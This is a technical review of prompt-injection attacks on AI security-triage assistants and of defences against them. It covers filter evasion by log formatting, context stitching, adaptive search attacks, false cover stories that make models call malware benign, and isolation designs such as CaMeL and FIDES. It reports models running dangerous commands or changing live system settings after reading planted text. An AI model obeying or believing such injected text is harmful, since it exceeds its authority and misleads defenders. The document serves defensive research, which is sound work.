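| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

The instruction not to execute fixes cut the rate to below 2 percent for seven of the eight models. It is easy to add and worth using wherever the assistant only needs to report. It does not protect against a false verdict, and a team cannot use it when the assistant needs to isolate machines.

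The filters caught almost none of the 32 attack texts. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one, the one that openly announced a system override. Google's Model Armor flagged none. Protect AI's classifier flagged one attack and one harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock filter did not inspect tool results, so it could not have caught text that arrived through a log search.

The filters that missed these texts caught them when Shah submitted them without the log formatting. He thinks the developers trained the filters mostly on direct orders, and that timestamps, service names and error traces make a planted command look like routine operations. The comparison supports his explanation, although it does not show which part of the formatting matters most. It also suggests running the filter on each field that an outsider can fill, before the software assembles the full record.

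### When a model notices the attack and acts anyway

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 72 percent of trials and never ran a planted command word for word, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of trials. According to Shah, these were investigation and repair commands that the model wrote itself, influenced by what it had read. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless controls, which supports this explanation.

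The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 is more ambiguous. It detected 80 percent of the injections and ran a dangerous command in 15.6 percent of the attack trials, but it also ran one in 18 percent of the trials with harmless logs. Some of those logs described completed repairs, and a model that repeats such a repair is dangerous even without an attacker. Llama 3.3 ran dangerous commands in 44 percent of its trials with harmless logs.

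In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system.

A likely explanation is that the planted text contained both a command and a false diagnosis. A model can reject the command but still believe the diagnosis and look for its own way to fix a fault that does not exist. Spotting the attack also leaves the model with the same task and tools, unless the surrounding software responds to the warning by removing the tools.

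Shah used an unvalidated list of text patterns to label commands dangerous or safe, so some of those labeled dangerous may have been reasonable. He also ended each trial at the first dangerous command, and a longer run could have produced more. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) examines the same gap in web-browsing agents. For each hostile page, it records whether a model flags the page when asked to classify it and whether the model follows the page's instructions when doing a task.

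### Text split across entries, and repeated attempts

Checking each field separately can miss an attack that is split across log entries. Karanjai and colleagues divided hostile text into fragments and put them in several entries. Each fragment looks harmless alone, but the model reads the whole batch and can put them together. This technique, which they call context stitching, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time. A filter could read the whole batch too, but the surrounding log text might then hide the attack, as it did in LogJack.

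The LogInject benchmark has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are hostile. The attacks were meant to conceal activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Against three commercial models without defences, they succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average and 88.2 percent at most. The researchers then combined input filtering, firmer prompt instructions and checks on the output, which reduced successful attacks by 90.4 percent and left what they call an 8.4 percent "residual vulnerability". The reduction is for all three defences together, so it doesn't show how much the filters contributed.

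The 8.4 percent is most plausibly a success rate per attempt. A 90.4 percent cut from the average of 83.4 percent leaves 8.0 percent, and the same cut from the maximum of 88.2 percent leaves 8.5. On that reading, and if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.084)ⁿ,

which is about 58 percent for ten attempts. An intruder who is guessing passwords makes ten attempts in a few seconds.

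Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose 8.4 percent of hostile texts always work against this system and the rest never do. Ten copies of one text then all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success stays at 8.4 percent. For ten texts chosen separately at random, it is still 58 percent. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, real attempts took until the 200th to reach the success rate that the formula predicts after eight. An attacker who learns from each failure can instead succeed more often than the formula predicts. The formula is useful for showing that a small success rate per attempt can become a large one over a campaign, but it predicts the exact figure poorly.

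### False alarms in a million records

Missed attacks are only half of the problem, because hostile text is rare among the records a company keeps. Let *p* be the share of records that contain an injection, *d* the share of those that the filter detects, and *f* the share of harmless records that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged record really contains an injection is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

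In a hypothetical example, the triage assistant's company stores one million records a day, 20 of which contain injected text. The filter detects 95 percent of injections and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, which would be respectable on a benchmark. It catches 19 of the 20 injections but also flags about 5,000 harmless records, so only about one flag in 264 is real. An analyst who spent one minute on each flag would need more than 80 hours to check one day's flags.

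Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but for half the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one in 50,000 harmless records. Changing what the filter reads helps much more. Suppose the assistant reads only the 2,000 records attached to alerts, and all 20 injections are among them because the intruder's activity set off those alerts. The same filter then gives 19 correct flags and about 10 false ones.

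The false-alarm rate might not stay at 0.5 percent after that change. Records attached to alerts are full of commands, encoded text and exploit attempts, which look more like injections than ordinary traffic does. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the 2,000 records would produce 99 false flags. A team therefore needs to measure the rate on its own alerts, because a vendor's figure for office documents is of little use here.

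### Attackers who revise their text

All of the detection rates so far come from tests on hostile text written in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests are misleading because a real attacker studies the defence and adjusts. They attacked 12 published defences, using a method suited to each. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

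In each round of their search attack, a language model proposes variations of a hostile text, the software submits each one to the defended system, and a second model scores how close it came to succeeding. The next round starts from the best candidates. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. Against filters, the attacker could also see the detector's decision and confidence score. The next table shows the results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for the last column, which covers AgentDojo as a whole.

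| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to the first success | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the search still succeeded in 71 percent of scenarios. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also cut the agent's useful work by almost half, so part of their apparent strength came from blocking harmless material. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notes about a new procedure. Nasr and colleagues point out that a detector that flagged these would also flag many genuine notes.

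The defences from the previous section did no better. In some tests, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time in the researchers' headline results. Against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with the search attack. GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model, but the search attack still succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios with no defence and in 49 percent with PIGuard.

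Some detectors depend partly on attackers not knowing how they work. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call again, since only the tool results could have prompted it. The search attack succeeded against MELON in 76 percent of cases when the attacking model had no details of how MELON works, and in 95 percent when it had them.

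The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

An outsider attacking the triage assistant has a harder job than these attackers had, because the outsider can't see the filter's confidence score or, usually, the assistant's answer. But anyone can download Protect AI's detector or PromptGuard and revise a text until it gets past the detector. The text would still have to work on the company's own model and instructions, which the attacker has not seen. The 71 to 94 percent is therefore a better measure of how the filters perform against a well-informed attacker than of what one company should expect to find in its logs.

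#### Replies and later tests

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) accepts the result and argues that a detector that scores 10 percent higher on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It proposes combining signals that work by unrelated mechanisms, so that the attacker has to defeat all of them with one text. It notes that the most durable signals use something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. The two positions are compatible if the stacked detectors missed similar attacks, which is likely for classifiers built in the same way, but a team would have to test whether its detectors are independent.

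*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for one narrow kind of filter, ordinary program code that checks each response before delivery. The study tested nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds, revising its approach after each response. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but the program code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

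This kind of check works for data whose form the defender knows in advance. For example, the triage assistant's software could search every summary for the company's access keys. But a false "benign" verdict contains no distinctive string to search for, and checking the summary does not cover the addresses that the assistant fetches.

The most recent test, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), reuses the 80 scenarios of Nasr and colleagues. An adaptive attacker limited to 25 queries succeeded in 6 of them, compared with 2 for an existing attack tool. These low numbers don't show that defences have caught up, because the attacker had only about a thirtieth of the earlier study's 800 queries. In the 2026 paper's wider tests, the defending models became less resistant as the attacking model became stronger, and Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker. The paper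 concludes that the problem remains unsolved.

### What to do with a flagged record

A filter that deletes suspicious text helps the intruder by removing evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes testing whether a planted string appears word for word in the final report, because it counts suppressing evidence as a failure in its own right. The same test would record separately whether the model acted on the string and whether it made an unintended tool call. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* applies a similar idea to ordinary tasks such as translation and counting. It plants instructions that also contain information the task needs, and checks whether the model obeys the instruction, uses the information or ignores both. A tester who counted only obedience would rate a defence as perfectly secure even if it made the model ignore the information too.

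Blocking also gives attackers a way to hide. If the software drops every record that the filter flags, an intruder can keep their own traffic from reaching the assistant by adding an obvious injection to it. The false injection warnings in the Gaslight implant were meant to exploit a similar reaction.

A filter is better used as an alarm. The prototype by Gazani and colleagues sends each blocked attempt to the SIEM as a high-severity alert with the sender's network address. When the flag is correct, an analyst learns that someone is targeting the model and has evidence about the intruder.

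When the filter flags a record for the triage assistant, the software should keep the original record, raise the alert's priority, and prevent the assistant from closing that alert or using its other tools on it until a person has looked. A false alarm then takes some of an analyst's time but loses no evidence. An intruder could exploit this by sending thousands of obvious injections to exhaust the analysts, so the software should group flags by source and incident before showing them to anyone.

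Filters that a determined attacker can evade will still catch some careless attackers, who appear to be growing in number. SC Media reports that a Google study of public web pages found 32 percent more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. The same article treats filtering as the first of three lines of defence and advises teams to assume that hostile text will get through. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful but limited. Flagged text is worth investigating, but a lack of flags doesn't justify giving the assistant more access.

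## Keeping the model that reads apart from the tools that act

If hostile text gets past the labels and filters, the triage assistant still has all four tools. *Architectural isolation* assumes that some hostile text will get through. Ordinary software outside the model controls the workflow so that untrusted text cannot choose the next action, even if it has completely taken over the model that read it.

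Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they restrict each agent to a narrower range of tasks. The principle covers only actions, so even with perfect isolation, a model can still be wrong about what it read, and false evidence can remain in its analysis.

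### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant's work between two models. The *privileged model* takes requests from the user and may call tools, but it never reads untrusted content. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted content and has no tools. A *controller*, ordinary software, runs the tools and passes values between the models.

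Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of a reported email.

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it in a variable called $EMAIL.
2. The controller fetches it and tells the privileged model only that the variable now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $EMAIL.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in $SUMMARY.
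5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $SUMMARY to the analyst.

The privileged model handles only the names of the variables. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model, because injected text cannot add an instruction to a fixed category name.

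If the controller works correctly and the user's request is trustworthy, injected text cannot add a tool call. Both conditions can fail in an operations centre. Analysts often paste log lines into the chat, and those lines reach the privileged model as part of the request. An attacker can also still influence the summary and use it to persuade the analyst to do what the assistant cannot. Willison called his solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

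### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including Willison's, and illustrate them with ten applications, such as file search, database queries and screening job applicants. None of the ten is alert triage, so the third column of this table extends their reasoning to security work.

| Pattern | What the software enforces | Analysis task it suits | What hostile text can still change |
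|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Turning an analyst's question into one of several saved log searches | Nothing, if the question contains no pasted evidence |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any result arrives | A routine check with the same steps for every reported email | The contents of the calls, such as the text of a report |
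| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Sorting thousands of alerts or files | The answer for that one item |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by variable name | Summarising an email or a decompiled function | The summary |
| Code then execute | The privileged model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | An investigation with several steps and foreseeable branches | The values that the program uses |
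| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's text once the model has turned it into a query | Answering an employee who pastes in a suspicious message and asks who else received it | The query |

Their file-search assistant shows why a fixed list of tools is not enough. An attacker who controls the name or contents of one file can make an assistant with a full command line run any command. If the assistant instead commits in advance to the commands for finding and moving files, the attacker can still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a shared network drive. The triage assistant would have the same weakness if its plan named only "search the logs" and "fetch an address", because an attacker who influenced both the search terms and the address could use the two tools to leak data.

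The better design runs a separate model on each file and accepts only a yes or no, or a category from a list. A hostile file can then affect only its own result. This map-reduce pattern also prevents the context stitching that Karanjai and colleagues measured, because no model reads the fragments of an attack together. But an intrusion may be visible only across many records, for example when someone tries one password on each of 500 accounts. Ordinary software can supply some of this information by counting failed logins per source address and giving the analyst the totals.

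### CaMeL

In the dual-model design, an attacker can still change a value inside a tool call that the user wanted, without adding a call. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in their 2025 paper on a system called CaMeL, and Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts them, but hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model will then send the document to the attacker.

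CaMeL closes this gap in four steps.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. Where a line needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, they record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from others carries their history with it.
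4. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and returns *allow* or *deny*.

In the example, the policy allows the message only if the user trusts the recipient's address. An address taken from the notes fails that test, so the system can refuse or ask the user.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change which calls the program contains, and that no call runs if the labels on its arguments violate the policy. Both guarantees assume that the user, the privileged model and the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has written correct labels and policies.

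*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning with formal definitions and proofs. In its example, a plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. An injection can make the model quote the notes in the reply unless the data is labelled. Labels mark anything the quarantined model derives from the notes as private, so no message reaches the attacker however that model behaves.

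The paper also gives an exception, in which the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer and sends the attacker a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. The planner wrote both numbers, so neither has a private label, but the attacker learns which branch ran. To stop this leak, the labels would have to follow the choice of branch as well as the data.

CaMeL's users must also write and maintain policies. Willison worries that people who constantly have to approve exceptions will start approving everything. He also notes a privacy advantage, which is that a small model on the company's own computers could do the quarantined work, since extracting a value is easier than planning. The provider of the privileged model would then never see the tool outputs. For logs that may contain passwords, this could matter as much as the protection against injection.

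### Information-flow labels and FIDES

CaMeL's labels come from an older technique called *information-flow control*, in which software tracks where data came from and where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Like most agents, the FIDES planner works one step at a time, without having to write the whole program in advance.

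#### How the labels combine

Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from a mixture is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U.

The join, written ⊔, gives the label of data derived from two sources. Each piece of data also has a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Here the join keeps only the people allowed to read both sources. If the security and network teams may read a firewall log, and the security and legal teams may read the case notes, only the security team may read a summary of both.

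The software checks these labels before each tool call against two policies.

- A consequential action, such as isolating a machine, requires that the decision to call the tool arose in a trusted context. A stricter version also requires trusted arguments.
- A call that sends data out requires R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of people allowed to read it.

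With only the second policy, an injection could still trigger a message, but that message could not carry data to anyone not allowed to have it.

#### Hiding values and restricting types

If the planner read an untrusted log entry directly, its whole context would become untrusted and it could no longer use its consequential tools. FIDES therefore hides each untrusted value in a variable and leaves the trusted values visible. In a web server log, the planner would see the time and status code, which the company's server filled in, and a variable name in place of the user agent.

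The planner can send a variable to a quarantined model and specify the type of answer it should return. FIDES ranks these types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A policy can then let an action depend on an untrusted yes or no, because that limits the attacker's influence to one bit, but refuse untrusted free text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) relies entirely on a similar rule, under which the quarantined agent may pass on integers and a few other restricted types, but never free text.

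#### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. This property concerns any two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secret parts. It requires that their public parts remain the same as each other after the effects of any sequence of steps that the agent might carry out are applied to both versions.

The definition holds the sequence of steps fixed, so it does not cover what an outsider learns from which steps the agent took. Suppose the triage assistant fetches a link from a phishing email only when the logs show that an employee clicked it. The server's owner sees the request and learns that someone clicked, even though the address contained no log data. Timing can leak information in the same way. Preventing these leaks would mean forbidding almost every outward call after the agent had read anything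 secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

They also assume that the labels are right. Correct labels are easier to assign for logs than for most documents, because a team can label each field by who fills it in. They mention that a system might relabel an untrusted document as trusted after an injection detector has cleared it. That would be a mistake for security evidence, because attackers often got past such detectors in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

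#### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested several planners on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic planner is an ordinary agent loop, and the hiding-only planner never reads the contents of its variables. The completion rates come from tests without attacks.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
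| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Hiding only, no policies | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

When the work was split between two models, 21 attacks still succeeded because the FIDES planner could open a variable and read the hostile text. The policy check stopped those attacks. Twenty attacks succeeded under a simpler control, in which the model lists the tools it needs and the software disables the rest before work begins.

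The zeros came from a fixed attack text, but a better-written one would not get past the policy check either, because unlike a detector, the check never evaluates wording. However, the counts leave out attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its tool calls or leaking data. This is reasonable for an office assistant, but a security team would have to count some of those cases, such as a summary that omits the intrusion.

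FIDES lost less performance with better models. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model and no policy checks, it performed only 6.3 percent worse than the basic planner. Each query to the quarantined model also adds a step, which takes time and tokens, and Costa and colleagues had not optimised for either.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that FIDES and CaMeL reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent in published work. They argue that this comparison is unfair because the tests let the undefended agent act freely, whereas real agents without such defences ask a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone.

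With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that asked for approval before every consequential action finished 24.3 percent of tasks unaided. FIDES, which asked only when a call failed its policy check, finished 50.1 percent. Prudentia, the researchers' own system, adds descriptions of the labels and policies to the planner's instructions so the planner can take them into account, and it finished 59.1 percent. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent against 75.7 percent.

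On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, injections diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and website. Prudentia blocked them all without needing any approval, and with GPT-4o it took about as many steps as the basic agent. However, the tasks consisted of posting a comment or upvoting a post. Unlike triage, these tasks don't require an agent to read anything a stranger wrote.

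### The triage assistant with a quarantined reader

The company can now divide the triage assistant in two. Suppose an alert reports a burst of failed logins. The controller gives the privileged model the alert's number, type and time, all of which the company's software filled in, and leaves out the usernames. The privileged model writes this plan:

```
records = search_logs(alert = 4127)
verdict = quarantined_model("Classify these records", records,
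          output = benign | suspicious | malicious | unclear)
source  = quarantined_model("Which address made the attempts?",
          records, output = IP address)
if verdict == benign:
    close_alert(4127)
else:
    report_to_analyst(verdict, source)
```

A hostile username in these records cannot make the assistant fetch a web address, run a script or isolate a machine, because the plan contains no such call. If the quarantined model refuses to answer or returns an answer that is not on the list, the controller should record "unclear" and send the alert to an analyst. Otherwise, text like the 38 false messages in the Gaslight implant could leave the alert unread.

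#### Two bits of influence

An answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a four-way verdict carries at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can therefore choose among only four outcomes. Before the division, the attacker could try to make the assistant write any text or call any tool. But the number of bits measures how many choices the attacker has, not how much harm each can do. In this plan, changing "malicious" to "benign" closes the alert, which may be all an intruder wants.

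The limit also applies to each answer separately, so if the quarantined model classifies 100 records one at a time, the attacker may influence all 100 verdicts. Separate verdicts are still safer than one verdict for the whole batch if a single "malicious" verdict keeps the alert open.

#### Well-formed but wrong

The network address gives the attacker many more choices, because IPv4, the older and still common format, has 32-bit addresses and so allows about 4.3 billion of them. A format check rejects a sentence placed where an address should be, but it accepts all of these addresses, including that of the company's own network gateway. If an analyst or a firewall blocks whatever the report names, hostile text can cause the kind of outage that Nguyen observed, even if the model calls no tools. The software can narrow the choice by accepting only addresses that occur in the records, or it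 can copy the source address from the field that the server filled in instead of taking it from the model.

Some indicators can carry instructions. A domain name can have about 250 characters, enough for a sentence with hyphens between the words, and a file path can hold more. Both would pass a format check. The privileged model should therefore see the verdict but handle domain names and file paths only as variables. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take a similar precaution with a coding agent that uses unfamiliar software. A quarantined model reduces the software's documentation to a formal list of functions, with names limited to 30 characters.

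### Investigations that change with the evidence

The main objection to these designs is that an investigator cannot plan the whole inquiry in advance. An analyst who decodes a command and finds an unfamiliar address in it will want to search for that address, and the next search will depend on the result. CaMeL's plan can respond to what the tools return only through branches that the planner wrote at the start. A fixed plan would soon be useless in malware analysis, where almost every step depends on what the code turns out to do.

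Good evidence supports the objection. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on data the agent has yet to read. It did in 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks, but in about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures occurred because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to block. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a similar loss when they designed an agent for database queries, because a model that never sees the results can't judge whether they answer the question.

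In *AgentDyn* (2026), the benchmark in which tool results can contain instructions the agent needs, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than without one. Attacks rarely succeeded against most of the defences, largely because the defences blocked too much.

#### Writing the branches in advance

One reply is that an agent can prepare for many outcomes without seeing any of them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tested this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost every action depends on what is visible. Their privileged model writes a complete plan with alternatives, and a quarantined model answers yes-or-no questions during the run, such as whether a cookie notice is showing.

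The plans had 213 lines and about 40 branches, roughly half of which never ran, whereas an average AgentDojo plan had 52 lines and about 4 branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of the leading models and improved some small open models by up to 19 percent.

Foerster and colleagues also found that hostile content cannot add an action to the plan but can still steer the agent into a branch that suits the attacker, by misleading the quarantined model about what is on the screen. They call this *branch steering*. The triage plan has the same weakness, since the verdict decides whether the alert closes. Adding branches makes a plan more adaptable but also gives the attacker more options.

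#### Asking a person to vouch for the data

Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user to *endorse* untrusted data. In their example, an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, its label changes to trusted, so the user makes one decision instead of approving ten actions separately.

This works for an email from a colleague but poorly for an intrusion, where an attacker probably wrote some of the evidence and no analyst can honestly vouch for a suspect's log entries. An analyst could endorse a single value after checking it, such as an address, but should not endorse the record it came from.

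#### Reading freely and acting rarely

FIDES offers the most useful reply for security work. When its planner opens a variable, the planner's context becomes untrusted and it loses the actions that the policies reserve for trusted contexts, but it can still use harmless tools. Most of an investigation is reading, so the triage assistant could follow the evidence from one log search to the next, changing its plan at every step, while the software blocked it from running scripts, fetching addresses or isolating machines.

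If the agent that Pasquini and colleagues attacked had used labels, its context would have become untrusted as soon as it read the poisoned log, and the software would have stopped the harmful repair or sent it to a person for approval. The agent would still have made the false diagnosis, and hostile text could still have led it to search the wrong logs.

The objection still holds for one action, closing alerts. Companies buy triage assistants largely to close false alarms without human help, and the decision to close an alert nearly always depends on evidence that an outsider could have written. A company can either require a person to approve each closure, which gives up much of the labor saving, or let the four-way verdict close alerts automatically and accept that an attacker may control the verdict. No planner design removes this choice, but a team can make it separately for each kind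 of alert, according to how much harm a wrong closure would do.

### Successors and adoption

Several operations centres now use more than one agent, which creates a problem for CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system with a database agent, an orchestrator that assigns work and an email agent. The database agent and the orchestrator receive text that an attacker planted in the database as a tool result, and treat it as untrusted. But when the orchestrator passes it on, the email agent's privileged model treats it as part of its request, and the attacker can use that agent to send out private data. A company that has one agent investigate and another respond would have the same problem unless the messages between them kept the labels that mark text as untrusted.

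*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. These rules can also require that something eventually happens. For example, an operations centre might require that every alert judged malicious reaches an analyst. A policy that only allows or denies individual calls cannot ensure this.

Moving these designs from one application to another is hard. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, left CaMeL out of one of its benchmarks because reproducing CaMeL's interpreter and policies there would have meant replacing the core of the defence. A security team that wanted to use CaMeL would have to write policies for its own tools.

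Microsoft has come closest to offering a product. On 20 May 2026 it released FIDES as a component of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, Microsoft, 2026). FIDES labels every piece of content and carries the labels through tool calls. Developers still need labels and policies that fit their data.

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes based on the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In one scenario, a stranger posts a request in a public repository asking the assistant to copy information from a private repository into a public comment. A label listing who may read the private material would let the software refuse the tool call that posts the comment, whatever the request said.

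These are prototypes, and they do not show that Copilot's users have this protection by default. Kolluri and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Copilot's chat assistant in Microsoft's code editor ran read-only tools automatically and asked the user to approve everything else.

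## Separating verified facts from the attacker's claims

Isolation stops hostile text from choosing the triage assistant's actions, but the assistant must still work out what happened from evidence that an intruder may have written. A model *obeys* an attacker when text in the evidence changes the task it performs, as when a malicious program attached to a reported email contains an order to report the program as harmless and the model complies. A model *believes* an attacker when it performs the right task but accepts a false statement about the facts, as when the program contains a false description of itself and the model uses that description to explain away evidence that the program is malicious.

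Many defences aim only to stop models from obeying instructions in untrusted text. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which proposes a model that tracks the source of every token, requires that untrusted text have no "instruction-level influence" on the output. A model could meet that requirement and still repeat an attacker's false claims.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) observes that a human examiner reads a planted note as a claim, while the model reads it as an instruction. In its demonstrations, plain text on a disk image alone made models relabel photographs they could not see.

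### How a false story changes a verdict

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how belief affects malware analysis, using 50 malicious Windows programs from a public collection. Ordinary software summarised each program's properties, the system functions it imports and its readable strings. A model then classified each program from its summary as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious, and gave a confidence score and an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 as malicious, and the researchers used those 35 for the attack.

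The researchers then added material that presented each program as a legitimate product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious features. The computer never executes this material, so the program behaves as before, and the summary still lists everything that looked suspicious. With one attempt per file, Gemini called 30 of the 35 files benign. When they instead planted plain orders to override the model's instructions, Gemini called none benign.

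They repeated the test with two other models and with 40 malicious Linux programs.

| Model | Windows files called benign | Windows files rated below malicious | Linux files called benign | Linux files rated below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% | 0% | 7.5% |

A lower verdict helps the attacker even if the file is still rated "suspicious", because analysts usually start with the files marked malicious. But the table overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, since the 35 Windows files are the ones Gemini had called malicious. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both with and without the story, so the story did not cause all of its 71.4 percent.

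The effect also depended on how well the attacker's claims fitted the file. In a separate comparison on Gemini, a text that only claimed good intentions changed the verdict to benign for 40 percent of the Windows files, while one that explained their suspicious functions did so for 82.9 percent. Most of the Linux programs resembled botnet software for small devices, which the claimed product explained less well.

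Choi and colleagues next told Gemini in the prompt that an attacker controls a file's strings and metadata, and that the model must verify any claims they contain about the file. In a fresh run, the number of benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 of 35 (43 percent), and no file's verdict got worse with the prompt. One likely reason for the remaining benign verdicts is that the summary contained no verified facts against which the model could check the claims.

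*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated logs from a 200-employee company. Fixed instructions planted in the logs made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite close one case and Gemini 4 close none. Canale then had another model write plausible cover stories and revise them after seeing each verdict. Within eight attempts, Flash-Lite closed 56 percent of the cases it had previously kept open. Gemini 4 closed 17 percent after the first attempt and no more in the next three.

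Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite a study by Thornton in which misleading comments in 100 code samples had no significant effect on leading models. A team testing its own model should therefore use both crude commands and stories that fit the evidence.

### Provenance checks

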